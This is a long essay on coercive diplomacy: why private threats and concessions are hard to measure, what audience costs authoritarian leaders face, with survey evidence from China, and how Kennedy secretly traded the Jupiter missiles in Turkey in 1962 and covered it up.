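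Katagiri and Min think public threats had so little effect because officials had too many public statements to read, and because those statements were meant for several audiences at once. Private messages were more consistent and, on average, more threatening. In October 1961 Kennedy welcomed a private correspondence with Khrushchev partly because the letters could be free of Cold War polemics.

Ranking acts above words agrees with Sechser's finding that threats followed by a show of force succeeded far more often. Ranking private words above public ones is less certain. Among statements by senior officials, the margin of error for the public effect includes the estimated private effect. Khrushchev had also withdrawn his first public ultimatum by May 1959, which gave Americans a reason to discount his later public statements.

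A worried White House may also have sought more private talks, rather than becoming worried because of them. Katagiri and Min found much the same pattern when they compared each week's documents with the previous week's messages, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. But counting documents that express worry shows what was on American leaders' minds, not whether they were any closer to giving way.

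Even so, the results support Kurizaki's case for private threats more than Takei's survey experiment did, because the officials who actually received private threats seem to have taken them at least as seriously as public ones.

### Concessions that never became public

Researchers can count only the threats and concessions they know about. If one government threatens another in private and the target quietly complies, both have reason to keep silent. The episode may then never enter a dataset, and in Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's monthly data, that month would appear peaceful.

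A threat recorded as a success may also have involved a private bargain. Sechser's measure of compliance records how far the target met the coercer's demands, not what the coercer gave in return. He includes the American threat to the Soviet Union in 1962, even though Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, made the most explicit version of it privately to the Soviet ambassador. Under his rules, the removal of the missiles from Cuba counts as compliance whatever the Americans promised about their own missiles in Turkey. Gibler and Hutchison call the same crisis one of the clearest examples of how audience costs help democracies, and mention only in a footnote that Kennedy may have made significant concessions in private.

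These two kinds of secrecy bias the success rate in opposite directions, though nobody knows how common either is. If 10 of Sechser's 87 successes depended on a hidden concession by the coercer, the share of threats that worked without one would fall from 41% to 37%. If 20 private threats had succeeded without leaving any trace, counting them would raise the overall rate to 47%.

The same gap makes it hard to compare face-saving devices. Scholars are most likely to find the secret deals that leaked, so secrecy may look less reliable than it is. The record includes leaders who suffered after a leak, but it may show no crisis at all for a leader who kept his secret and stayed in office. Many of the Berlin documents remained classified for decades, and Katagiri and Min point out that scholars cannot fully observe the private messages governments are exchanging now.

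## What holds authoritarian leaders to account when they back down

A dictator who backs down faces no election, so scholars long assumed that he had little to lose. Fearon's suggestion that democracies signal their intentions more clearly rests on that assumption. McGillivray and Smith added in 2000 that removing a dictator is much harder than removing an elected leader, since it often requires social unrest and may require a civil war. If this reasoning is right, other governments should doubt a dictator's threats, and a threatened dictator should find it fairly easy to give in.

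Weeks disputed this assumption in 2008, arguing that most dictators depend on officials who can get rid of them.

### When officials can remove a dictator

In Weeks's theory, a leader can generate audience costs if some group at home is able and willing to punish him, that group disapproves of backing down, and foreign governments can see that he is at risk. She saw no reason why generals or party officials would mind a failed bluff less than voters do, so she explained the differences between regimes by the first and third conditions.

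An official who joins a plot that fails may go to prison or worse, so before he commits, he wants to know that enough others will join. Weeks compares his position to the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone.

In an invented example, an official gains *g* if a plot he joins succeeds and loses *h* if it fails. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above *h*/(*g* + *h*). With *g* at 4 and *h* at 10, he needs a 71% chance. If the leader's secret police would kill him instead of sacking him, *h* might rise to 40, and he would need 91%. If he instead owes his post to the leader and would probably lose it under a successor, *g* might fall to 1. With *h* still at 10, he would again need 91%.

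Dictators have both watched for opponents and given officials a stake in keeping them in power. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Augusto Pinochet used their control of the intelligence services to find opponents. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia gave high office to men from obscure backgrounds, who would lose everything if he fell. By contrast, nearly all senior Soviet officials kept their posts when Khrushchev was removed.

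Foreigners can often tell from news reports whether anyone in an authoritarian regime could remove its leader. Western newspapers reported on factions in Moscow and Buenos Aires. They also reported that Kim Il Sung of North Korea had once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, which gave readers little reason to think that anyone there could remove him.

### Which dictators other states take seriously

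Weeks sorted regimes using a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In a single-party regime, the party controls most access to office. In a military regime, senior officers have a regular way to influence policy and appointments. In a personalist regime, the leader personally controls the security services, and high office depends on his favour. Weeks added monarchies, separating those where the ruling family governs as a group from those where the king rules alone, as the Shah of Iran did.

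She then studied 1,582 disputes between 1946 and 1999 to see how often the target answered the first military threat or action with one of its own. The table shows her estimates after allowing for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Regime that acted first | Chance that the target resisted |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
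| Monarchy ruled by a family | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

When Weeks treated all non-democracies as one group, democracies met less resistance to their threats, as Schultz had found. When she separated non-democracies by type, the democratic advantage over single-party states disappeared. Most of the advantage had come from comparing democracies with an average that included personalist and unstable regimes. New democracies also did badly, which she attributes to foreigners not yet knowing whether the new rules would hold.

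Weeks's results have the same weakness as Schultz's, since a target that doesn't resist may not have complied either. Personalist leaders may also meet more resistance for reasons unrelated to audience costs. Many weaken their own armies to prevent coups, so their forces may be worse than they look on paper. Weeks replies that the coercer's share of military power doesn't predict resistance even among other regimes, where the figures are more reliable. That makes military weakness a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it. Personalist leaders may also pick fights over things that other states care about more.

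The data end in 1999, and a regime's type can change. Scholars usually class China as a single-party state, but Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* refers to Xi Jinping's consolidation of political power there. If Xi now personally controls promotions and the security services, China would be closer to the personalist group by Weeks's criteria. Officials in that group are the least able to punish a leader for backing down.

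### Why Beijing allows some protests and stops others

Weeks's theory does not depend on ordinary citizens, but Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that they can also make it risky for a leader to back down. People who gather to denounce a foreign government may turn on their own, and sending police against patriotic protesters makes a government look bad. Allowing protests therefore makes it more dangerous for the Chinese government to concede. Foreign governments that see this have more reason to believe it will hold firm, and some reason to compromise before the protests get out of hand. If the Chinese government stops the protests early, it stays free to make a deal and shows foreign governments that it wants one.

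In the condition *v* + *k* < *w*, allowing protests raises the capitulation cost *k*, while preventing them keeps it down. Chinese leaders therefore have some choice over how much public anger they face, which democratic leaders usually lack.

Chinese leaders have allowed some nationalist protests and suppressed others. According to a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2014) summary of Weiss's book *Powerful Patriots*, they permitted anti-American demonstrations in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but repressed them in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. They tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996. In a study of the two American crises, Weiss concludes that China's handling of the protests affected what American officials believed about its resolve.

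The Chinese government has never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue that matters most to Chinese nationalists. If it used protests only for show, it would probably allow them over Taiwan first. It may see no need for them because it thinks nobody doubts its resolve over Taiwan, but the ban also fits Weiss's claim that protests are a real danger to the government.

Leaders have a motive to exaggerate that danger. In her 2013 testimony, *China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas*, Weiss compared Chinese leaders who point to nationalist feeling with an American president who points to Congress and says his hands are tied. Deng Xiaoping told Japanese officials in 1987 that if more problems came up, it would become impossible to explain them to the people, but he might have said this even if he wasn't worried.

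Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, formally model an autocrat who uses her control of the media to draw citizens into anti-foreign protests. They assume that the larger a protest is, the more likely it is to turn against her. If so, a small, orderly march should do little to impress foreigners, because it poses almost no risk to the government.

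### Online anger and the Scarborough Shoal crisis

Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that public anger can strengthen a threat even when leaders are secure and nobody is protesting. Vivid hostility gets foreigners' attention and makes them take the state's threats more seriously. They also see the state managing the anger, so they infer that it will carry out the threat only if they refuse its demands. This provides some of the assurance that Pauly finds missing from many attempts at coercion.

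Chubb examines the 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, a group of tiny outcrops 120 miles west of Subic Bay. According to the Asia Society, about a month into the standoff, official hints and threatening editorials in the state media set off a wave of online calls for war. The Philippine government soon resumed negotiations. On 15 June, after ten weeks, it withdrew its vessels. *Learning the Lessons of Scarborough Reef*, in The National Interest, calls this a clear tactical victory for China, which has controlled the shoal since. Chubb concludes that the online nationalism helped to deter the Philippines from resisting.

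It is hard to say how much the angry posts helped, because Philippine leaders also faced Chinese ships and official threats and might have withdrawn anyway. The Philippines later brought an arbitration case against China under the law of the sea and won.

A survey experiment in 2022 gives mixed support to both Weiss and Chubb. About 1,000 people in each of 11 Asian and Pacific countries read about an accidental clash between their country and China. At first both governments kept the clash secret, and China privately threatened force and economic punishment. Respondents estimated how likely China was to carry out each threat and how likely it was to back down. They then read that China had made the crisis public through a threatening official statement, a wave of online warmongering or mass street protests. After that, they answered the same questions again.

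After the crisis became public, 43% of respondents raised their estimate of China's resolve and 39% lowered it. On average, they came to think China was less likely to back down but no more likely to use force. They took street protests as good evidence that China would not yield, as Weiss would expect, but as the weakest of the three signs that it would escalate. Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seemed to see protests as a way to vent anger. Vietnamese respondents discounted the online anger, perhaps because they know from experience how a communist party can manage public anger.

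The anger also provoked some people. Nearly 20% became more favourable to sending military reinforcements and 17% became less so, while most didn't change their minds. The gap is small, and because every respondent saw the crisis become public, there was no control group to show how much answers change when people are simply asked twice. Still, the results offer little encouragement to a government that hopes to frighten a foreign public. In a second 2026 article, *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, Chubb finds that people who already dislike a country are more likely to see it as resolute, which may harden their opposition to compromise.

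### What Chinese citizens think of an empty threat

For *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, Li and Chen (2021) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. For the first two waves, they translated Tomz's story about a country that invades its neighbour and replaced the American president with the Chinese government.

In their 2018 preprint, disapproval was 12 points higher when the government had threatened force and then done nothing than when it had stayed out from the start. The difference was 5.6 points in the first wave, which could easily be due to chance, and 14 points in the second. Most of the extra disapprovers in China would otherwise have been neutral, whereas those in Tomz's American survey would otherwise have approved.

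| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, China | Rise in disapproval, United States (Tomz) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened force | 12 points | 16 points |
| Displayed force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force without losing any soldiers | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force and lost soldiers | 13 points | 32 points |

Li and Chen think the Chinese public rewards its government for showing strength, which offsets some of the disapproval for the retreat. The drop from 12 points to about 7 is close to what chance could produce with some 650 people in each group. The contrast with America in the last two rows is much clearer. If it holds in real crises, a Chinese leader who has escalated a long way can back down with less public disapproval than an American president can.

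The story may have puzzled Chinese readers, whose government officially opposes intervening in other countries' affairs, so for the third wave Li and Chen wrote one about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Compared with when China stayed neutral, disapproval was 7 points higher when it promised troops and never sent them, and 10 points higher when it sent them and pulled them out halfway. Keeping the promise made no difference to disapproval, even though the mission failed in every version. Of those who disapproved and gave a reason, 62% mentioned China's international reputation and credibility.

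Takei and colleagues cite similar findings from Russia, but the more detailed evidence comes from China. There, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two experiments for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), one about an invented crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of the government more when it had only made vague threats that came to nothing.

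Americans in Trager and Vavreck's experiment, by contrast, punished even a vague threat when nothing followed. The wording and disputes differed between the studies, so the American and Chinese publics may be more alike than the results suggest. But if Chinese leaders can gain approval from bluster, they can sound tough in public while compromising in private. Foreign governments that know this should pay less attention to vague threats from Beijing and more to specific ones.

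### Which reasons for yielding the public accepts

For a threatened state, the most relevant experiment is by Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*. In 2015 they gave Chinese respondents a story about a conflict with Japan and measured approval of a leader who made concessions. They then tested whether approval changed when the leader backed down in one of five ways:

- He pledged to use economic sanctions instead of force.
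- He invoked China's identity as a peaceful nation.
- He cited what a conflict would cost China's development.
- He accepted mediation by the United Nations.
- He backed down in the face of American military threats.

The first four all raised the leader's approval compared with conceding without any of them. The American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks. The leader made concessions in every version, so the threat itself caused this drop, which is a capitulation cost in an authoritarian state.

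A threat had the opposite effect in Quek's American experiment, perhaps because the Chinese respondents, unlike the Americans, were thinking of a territorial dispute of their own.

*A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (The Diplomat, 2014) had already reported a survey that pointed to the appeal of economic arguments. An analyst quoted in the article thought many Chinese citizens would accept a national-interest case against war if war would endanger economic ties. Among respondents born in the 1990s, the generation with the most patriotic schooling, only 37% approved of sending troops over the islands that China disputes with Japan.

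Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval rose when the government said that restraint now would lead to success later, or when it emphasised China's history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers. The first argument is useful to a leader who yields, because nobody can prove him wrong for years. The second is riskier because it reminds people why yielding to foreigners is shameful, and because the experiment tested a government that held back rather than one that obeyed a demand.

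A leader can also call the outcome a victory. *Win-Win Deescalation* (Quek and Koo 2024) tested such claims in China during the trade war with the United States. Some of them made people feel that China had won and reduced public disapproval of backing down. But the same claims from the American side could undermine this effect, even if the Americans had backed down. A coercer who wants compliance may therefore have to let the other government claim victory without claiming it too. Few elected leaders would like that, and one who faces an election soon may refuse.

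In another set of experiments, Quek and Chan tested methods that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. These methods made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when they didn't like the rival any better. They worked less well on highly patriotic people, unless those people could easily tell that the government was trying to persuade them. Perhaps they go along with an unwelcome policy once they can tell that the state wants them to.

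### Whether people answer honestly

Respondents in China may fear that criticising the government will get them into trouble. But in Li and Chen's first two survey waves, 41% disapproved of what the government had done and 33% approved, so many people were willing to express disapproval. The crisis was also hypothetical, which made it safer to discuss than corruption or the leader's family.

Random assignment deals with part of the problem. If fear silences the same number of critics in every group, the difference between the groups is unaffected. If it silences the same *share* of critics, the true audience cost is higher than Li and Chen's estimate. Suppose that 35% truly disapprove of staying out, 55% truly disapprove of an empty threat, and a quarter of the critics in each group keep quiet. The survey would show 26% and 41%, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. People might also give answers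 they consider patriotic, which would make the public look more warlike than it is.

A bigger worry is that the sample was younger, more urban and more educated than China's population. About 90% of respondents in the first two waves had a college degree. Respondents with degrees reacted more strongly to an empty threat than the few without them, so the figure for all Chinese adults could be lower. The surveys are also more than ten years old.

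### Whether disapproval reaches the leader

Li and Chen asked 2,063 people what they would do if they were unhappy with the government's foreign policy. About 40% said they would do nothing, and another 15% said the state was doing fine. About 14% would talk to friends, 17% would complain on social media and 11% would complain to the government, while only 2% mentioned protest.

Chinese leaders answer to the much smaller group that has a say in choosing them, fewer than 500 people by one estimate that Li and Chen cite. Since nobody can survey those people, Li and Chen used party members with degrees as the nearest match. Half of them would act on their disapproval, compared with 40% of people who had neither a degree nor party membership. These figures count talking to friends as action. Without it, they fall to 36% and 27%.

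They also found that an empty threat raised disapproval by 6 points among party members and 11 points among everyone else. This is weak evidence against Weeks, whose theory depends on insiders caring about empty threats. Only 161 party members were in the group that read about staying out, so the difference could easily be chance, and ordinary party members rank far below the Politburo.

Li and Chen acknowledge that they don't know how leaders perceive public disapproval or react to it. The Chinese government probably knows about much of it, since it monitors social media closely and worries about posts that could bring people onto the streets. In *How Crisis Visibility Conditions Public Opinion Influence on Foreign Policy*, Yuxiang Chen (2025) compared three crises for signs that the government also acts on public opinion. He found that Beijing escalated in the two highly visible crises,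 the border conflict with India in 2020 and 2021 and Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, but held back in the less visible one, over a Chinese oil rig in 2014.

The pattern fits both a government that yields to public pressure and one that publicises a crisis after it has already decided to escalate. A crisis's visibility to the public is also hard to judge because, according to the Asia Society account, Beijing tried to minimise public knowledge of the deadly clashes with India in the summer of 2020.

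### Media control against personal risk

An authoritarian government that wants to give in can keep the demand out of the news or describe its concession as something else. Beijing's handling of the 2020 clashes suggests that it can keep at least part of a crisis quiet, but not that it used that secrecy to make concessions. The evidence that relabelling works is stronger, since Quek and Johnston, Weiss and Dafoe, and Quek and Koo each found descriptions of restraint that Chinese citizens accepted. Unlike an experimenter, a real government could also repeat its description for weeks and delete the replies.

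An authoritarian government may not want to hide a foreign threat from its citizens, however. In *Strategic Censorship?*, Chung (2025) studied how an authoritarian government censors news of other countries' trade complaints. It suppresses complaints from neutral countries, which might make citizens worry that it is breaking the rules, but lets through some provocative complaints from hostile states, which make citizens defensive. A government that treated a rival's ultimatum this way would make backing down more damaging to itself at home. It might do so by mistake, or deliberately to get better terms.

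Censorship also can't hide a retreat from the generals and officials who have to carry it out. Whether they punish the leader for it depends more on Weeks's conditions than on press freedom, and her results suggest that officials in single-party states are about as dangerous to a leader as voters are in a democracy.

Losing office is also worse for a dictator than for an elected leader, because he may lose his freedom or his life with it. To use invented numbers, if an elected leader who gives in has a 30% chance of losing office, and losing it would do him 10 units of harm, his expected loss is 3. If a dictator has only a 5% chance of losing office but would suffer 100 units of harm, his expected loss is 5. A personalist leader may therefore still be terrified of being removed, even if his officials can hardly ever do it.

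Weeks uses Saddam Hussein to illustrate a leader who hunted down dissent and filled his government with relatives, so her theory implies that he had little to fear from retreating. Yet Goudsouzian and al-Marashi argue that fear of a coup helped keep him in Kuwait. Both views could be right if a coup was unlikely but would have killed him. Goudsouzian and al-Marashi are interpreting one leader's motives, and there are no statistics on how often such fears have led dictators to refuse a demand.

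A leader who has built his reputation on national strength may also lose more by yielding. Quek and Johnston's finding that American threats hurt most among nationalists supports this, because such a leader depends on nationalists. Nobody has compared leaders who built their reputations this way with leaders who didn't.

Weeks's third condition, that foreigners must be able to see a leader's insecurity, matters only when the leader is making threats, because a danger that nobody else knows about can't make his threats believable. When he is the target, a hidden danger affects his decision as much as a visible one. A coercer may conclude that a personalist leader is free to give in because nobody seems able to remove him, and may not learn otherwise until the leader has refused.

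## The secret missile trade of 1962 in the documents

During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders could not tell how much Nikita Khrushchev could concede and survive. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later recalled wondering whether a Soviet general or a member of the Politburo would put a pistol to Khrushchev's head and order him to launch the missiles. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reprints his recollection alongside Soviet documents on the crisis. President Kennedy also had critics to fear, with congressional elections coming in early November.

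In public, Khrushchev agreed to take Soviet nuclear missiles out of Cuba, and Kennedy promised not to invade the island. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The coercer therefore hid part of what it gave in return for the target's public retreat.

### How the Jupiters came to be in Turkey

In 1959 the Eisenhower administration agreed to base fifteen Jupiter intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Turkey. They were inaccurate and took hours to fire, and a sniper's bullet could disable one. A surprise attack would probably destroy them on the ground, so they were useful only for striking first. In February 1961 a congressional committee called them obsolete and urged the new administration to instead send a Polaris submarine, which could hide at sea with sixteen missiles aboard.

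Kennedy installed the Jupiters anyway. Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes a State Department official who advised in June 1961 that cancelling them "might seem a weakness", because Khrushchev had just taken a hard line at a summit in Vienna. Bernstein thinks Kennedy probably agreed, in which case the missiles were in Turkey partly because he had not wanted to look as if he was giving in. The Turkish government also wanted them, partly for prestige.

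Several of Kennedy's associates later claimed that he had ordered the Jupiters out before the crisis. Bernstein found only a question, in an August 1962 memorandum, about what the Defense Department could do about them. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told Bernstein that the order came after the crisis. American officials later played down the secret promise by saying that the missiles were leaving anyway. But if Kennedy had given no order before the crisis, Khrushchev gained something he could not otherwise have counted on.

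### Looking for a trade that did not look like one

Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba on 16 October, and he and a group of advisers called the ExComm spent six days discussing what to do. On 17 October Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged him to make clear, before using force, that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. Two days later Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said the United States would at least have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy.

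Yet when Stevenson proposed on 20 October to offer a trade when announcing the naval blockade, the others criticised him sharply. He had also suggested giving up the American base at Guantánamo, and they did not want to open with concessions. Kennedy accepted that he might have to give up the Jupiters later if the Soviet Union raised the matter. His brother Robert, the attorney general, told one of Stevenson's aides that "we will have to make a deal at the end" but that they had to stand firm first. Much of the quarrel was therefore about when to make concessions.

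After Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, American officials considered several ways of disguising a trade:

- Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official, suggested a general rule that nuclear powers would not base nuclear missiles in countries that had none of their own. The rule would have covered Cuba, Turkey and Italy without mentioning a bargain.
- Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, wanted NATO to create a joint nuclear force and retire the Jupiters as part of the change.
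- Kennedy himself hoped that the Turks would offer to give the missiles up.
- Raymond Hare, the ambassador to Turkey, reluctantly raised the possibility of a secret agreement with Moscow, which the Turks would not know about.

The first three ideas needed the agreement of Turkey or of NATO as a whole. According to Bernstein, Kennedy seemed to think he had to settle or attack by about 30 October. A secret deal needed only two governments, so it was faster and less embarrassing.

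### Two Soviet proposals and one American reply

On Friday 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter implying that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. He did not mention Turkey. On Saturday morning a second letter arrived, this one public, in which he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy complained that the Russians had made the proposal "in the most difficult possible way". Once the demand was public, he could no longer sound out the Turks in private, and their government soon rejected the idea openly. A private request to remove the same missiles would have been easier to grant.

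Khrushchev may have added the demand because he thought Kennedy was ready to accept it. In November his deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, told the Cubans that Soviet leaders "had not thought at all about the bases in Turkey" until the American columnist Walter Lippmann suggested a trade on 25 October. Garthoff (1995) reports the remark in *Russian Foreign Ministry Documents On the Cuban Missile Crisis* but warns that some of what was said in those talks may be inaccurate. Fidel Castro hated the trade, so Mikoyan had a reason to make it sound like an American idea.

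The ExComm met three times that Saturday. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, warned that the Soviet Union would next demand that the whole NATO area give up nuclear weapons. Bundy said that the United States could not appear to sell out an ally for its own benefit. Kennedy replied that he would find it hard to justify risking nuclear war over missiles of so little military value. He added that the United States would be in a difficult position if it refused to discuss a trade and then attacked Cuba. He expected allies to blame him for giving up the missiles, but also expected blame for starting a war over them.

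That day a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, and some advisers pressed for an attack. One plan was to disarm the Jupiters, tell the Soviet Union, and then bomb Cuba. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson asked why the United States did not accept the trade if it was prepared to give up the Jupiters anyway.

Kennedy's written reply, *Message to Chairman Khrushchev Calling for Removal of Soviet Missiles From Cuba* (1962), accepted the terms of Friday's letter and did not mention the Jupiters. He insisted that work on the bases stop first and that "all weapons systems in Cuba capable of offensive use" become inoperable.

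A smaller group then met in the president's office. At Rusk's suggestion, they agreed that Robert Kennedy would deliver the letter to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and tell him in person that the Jupiters would also be removed. Bundy counted nine men in the room and wrote that they agreed "without hesitation" to tell nobody else. Robert Kennedy saw Dobrynin at 7.45 that evening. When the full ExComm met again at nine, he told its members that they would wait another day before deciding on the Soviet offer, and he kept the promise secret from the advisers who had not been in the smaller group.

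### Two accounts of the meeting with Dobrynin

Dobrynin cabled his account of the meeting to Moscow that night. Robert Kennedy's account came out in 1969, a year after his death, in his memoir *Thirteen Days*.

| Subject | Dobrynin's cable | Robert Kennedy's memoir |
|---|---|---|
| The Jupiters | The president was ready to agree on their removal, which would take four to five months | There could be no exchange under threat, but the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis |
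| The reason for secrecy | Announcing the withdrawal now would tear NATO apart | He mentions no request for secrecy, only that NATO would have to make the decision |
| The deadline | A reply the next day, as "a request, and not an ultimatum" | A commitment by the next day, as "a statement of fact" and not an ultimatum |
| What would happen otherwise | The United States might bomb the bases, and the Soviet Union would surely respond in Europe | The United States would remove the bases itself, and Americans and Russians would die |

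In both accounts, Robert Kennedy combined a threat with a promise and refused to call the threat an ultimatum. Dobrynin replied that his government would never have accepted one. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, whose comments the National Security Archive reprints, think Kennedy was deliberately trying to make the demand less insulting. They also note that his prediction of Soviet retaliation in Europe made an American attack seem less likely, and they infer that he was asking Khrushchev to help the president avoid a war as well as threatening one.

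Khrushchev's memoirs give yet another version, in which Robert Kennedy warns that the American military might overthrow the president. Dobrynin's cable contains only a passing remark that some generals and others were "itching for a fight". Bernstein suspects that Khrushchev or Dobrynin embellished the story or misunderstood Robert Kennedy. He adds that the story let Khrushchev appear as the statesman who saved the president from his own generals, rather than as a leader who had obeyed a threat.

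### The letter that Robert Kennedy gave back

On Sunday 28 October Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. He was in such a hurry that the broadcast went out an hour and a half before his instructions reached Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA*, reported that Robert Kennedy received the news with great relief and again asked for strict secrecy about Turkey. Even the president's press secretary did not know. In public, the president praised Khrushchev's "statesmanlike decision" in his *Statement by President Kennedy on Receipt of Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962).

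Khrushchev also wrote President Kennedy a confidential letter that day. He set out what Robert Kennedy had promised, including the timetable of four to five months, and said he understood why the president could not discuss it openly. On 29 October Dobrynin delivered the letter to Robert Kennedy, who gave it back the next day.

The two men's reports of that second conversation contradict each other. According to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy twice confirmed that there was an understanding on Turkey but refused to put it in writing. He said such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". But in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he had called the letter misleading and told Dobrynin that there "never could be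 any kind of a deal" over the Turkish bases, and that Dobrynin had said he understood.

Dobrynin's version is more believable. He reported each meeting on the day it took place, in secret cables that Robert Kennedy could not have expected Americans to read. Robert Kennedy dated this memorandum 30 October, and he put the same date on his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), which describes the meeting of 27 October. Both of his denials therefore date from the day he got rid of the letter. Even so, he wrote that he expected a "satisfactory resolution" of the Turkish problem within four or five months, the same period Dobrynin had reported.

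Bundy later described the American denials as usually true "in the narrowest sense", since the president had refused to call the promise part of a bargain. But it was in effect a bargain, because Robert Kennedy made the promise to get the missiles out of Cuba, and it depended on Khrushchev settling the crisis and keeping quiet.

Khrushchev had to trust a promise that he could not prove Kennedy had made. In Yarhi-Milo's theory, a secret promise is believable because the other side could seriously harm the leader by exposing it. Robert Kennedy refused to accept the letter, which made exposure less dangerous and so weakened that reason for believing the promise. He offered his word instead, and invited Dobrynin to check with Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, the president's adviser on Soviet affairs. He also reminded Dobrynin that the president had kept another oral promise, made earlier that year,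 to withdraw some American troops from Thailand.

### Whom the secret protected

Secrecy in 1962 mainly protected the coercer, whereas in Kurizaki's model it protects a target that gives in to a private threat. Kennedy had made a concession in response to a Soviet demand, and he did not want the Turks, the other allies, Congress or most of his own government to find out.

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing the withdrawal would "seriously tear apart NATO", but he probably exaggerated. Bernstein concludes that West Germany and Britain, and probably the Netherlands, would have disliked an open trade. Canada would have welcomed it, and Italy, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Norway probably would have too. Belgium's ambassador to NATO had proposed one on 25 October. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, would have trusted President Kennedy less, but he depended too heavily on American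 protection to leave the alliance.

The danger at home may have been greater. Bernstein thinks Republicans would have accused Kennedy of selling out American interests, the Democrats might have lost badly in November, and officials who wanted to attack Cuba would have worked against Kennedy's later policies. Robert Kennedy's remark about his career suggests that the brothers were thinking about their own voters as well as the Turks.

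Kennedy may still have been willing to accept an open trade if he had no other way to avoid war. In 1987 Rusk disclosed a fallback plan from that Saturday night. If Khrushchev refused the private offer, Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, would ask the Secretary-General to propose the exchange publicly. Kennedy could then have agreed to a United Nations appeal instead of a Soviet demand. He never had to use the plan, so nobody knows whether he would have gone through with it.

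Khrushchev could tell only a few people about the promise. According to Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, the president thought it would help Khrushchev to tell his colleagues in the Presidium, the top party body, that the missiles in Turkey would be removed too. The Presidium could remove him from office, so in Weeks's terms it was the right audience. But the promise could not help his standing with foreign governments and the public, who did not know about it.

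Khrushchev also benefited from the secrecy. When Mikoyan went to Havana in November, he did not tell Castro about the understanding over Turkey. Castro already resented the withdrawal, and he would have been angrier still to learn that Khrushchev had traded the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey.

### Taking the missiles out

The American government then had to remove the Jupiters without revealing why, and the National Security Archive (2023) has reconstructed how it did so. American officials described the change as "modernization", in which Polaris submarines patrolling the Mediterranean would replace obsolete missiles. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed the thirty Jupiters in Italy, but the Americans removed those too because removing only the ones in Turkey would have looked suspicious.

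The Italian government agreed in January 1963 to give up its missiles, but the Turkish general staff stalled. The Polaris submarines that would replace the missiles were better weapons, but the Turks could neither see them nor share control of them. The White House cancelled planned cuts in military aid, promised more aid, and sped up delivery of fighter-bombers. It also sent a Polaris submarine to the port of Izmir, where its visit got good press. The secret concession to Moscow therefore required a side payment to Turkey.

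On 30 March the State Department reminded its embassies to avoid comparing the removal of the Jupiter missiles with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. Embassies were not to help journalists photograph the work, but they were to discourage anyone from stopping photographers on public roads, since that would make the removal seem mysterious. McNamara put a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why he had the job. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, almost six months after the promise and about four weeks later than Robert Kennedy had estimated.

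### How the secret lasted and how it came out

Kennedy began misleading people within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast. He told former President Truman by telephone that "we rejected" the trade, and gave similar accounts to former Presidents Eisenhower and Hoover. The calls survive on his tapes, as the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) recounts. In 1963 McNamara assured a congressional committee that there had been "absolutely no deal".

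The harshest part of the cover-up was an attack on Adlai Stevenson in The Saturday Evening Post (1962). Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, two journalists close to the president, quoted an anonymous official who said that "Adlai wanted a Munich" because he had favoured exchanging bases. Readers were unlikely to suspect Kennedy of making a trade that his own circle called appeasement.

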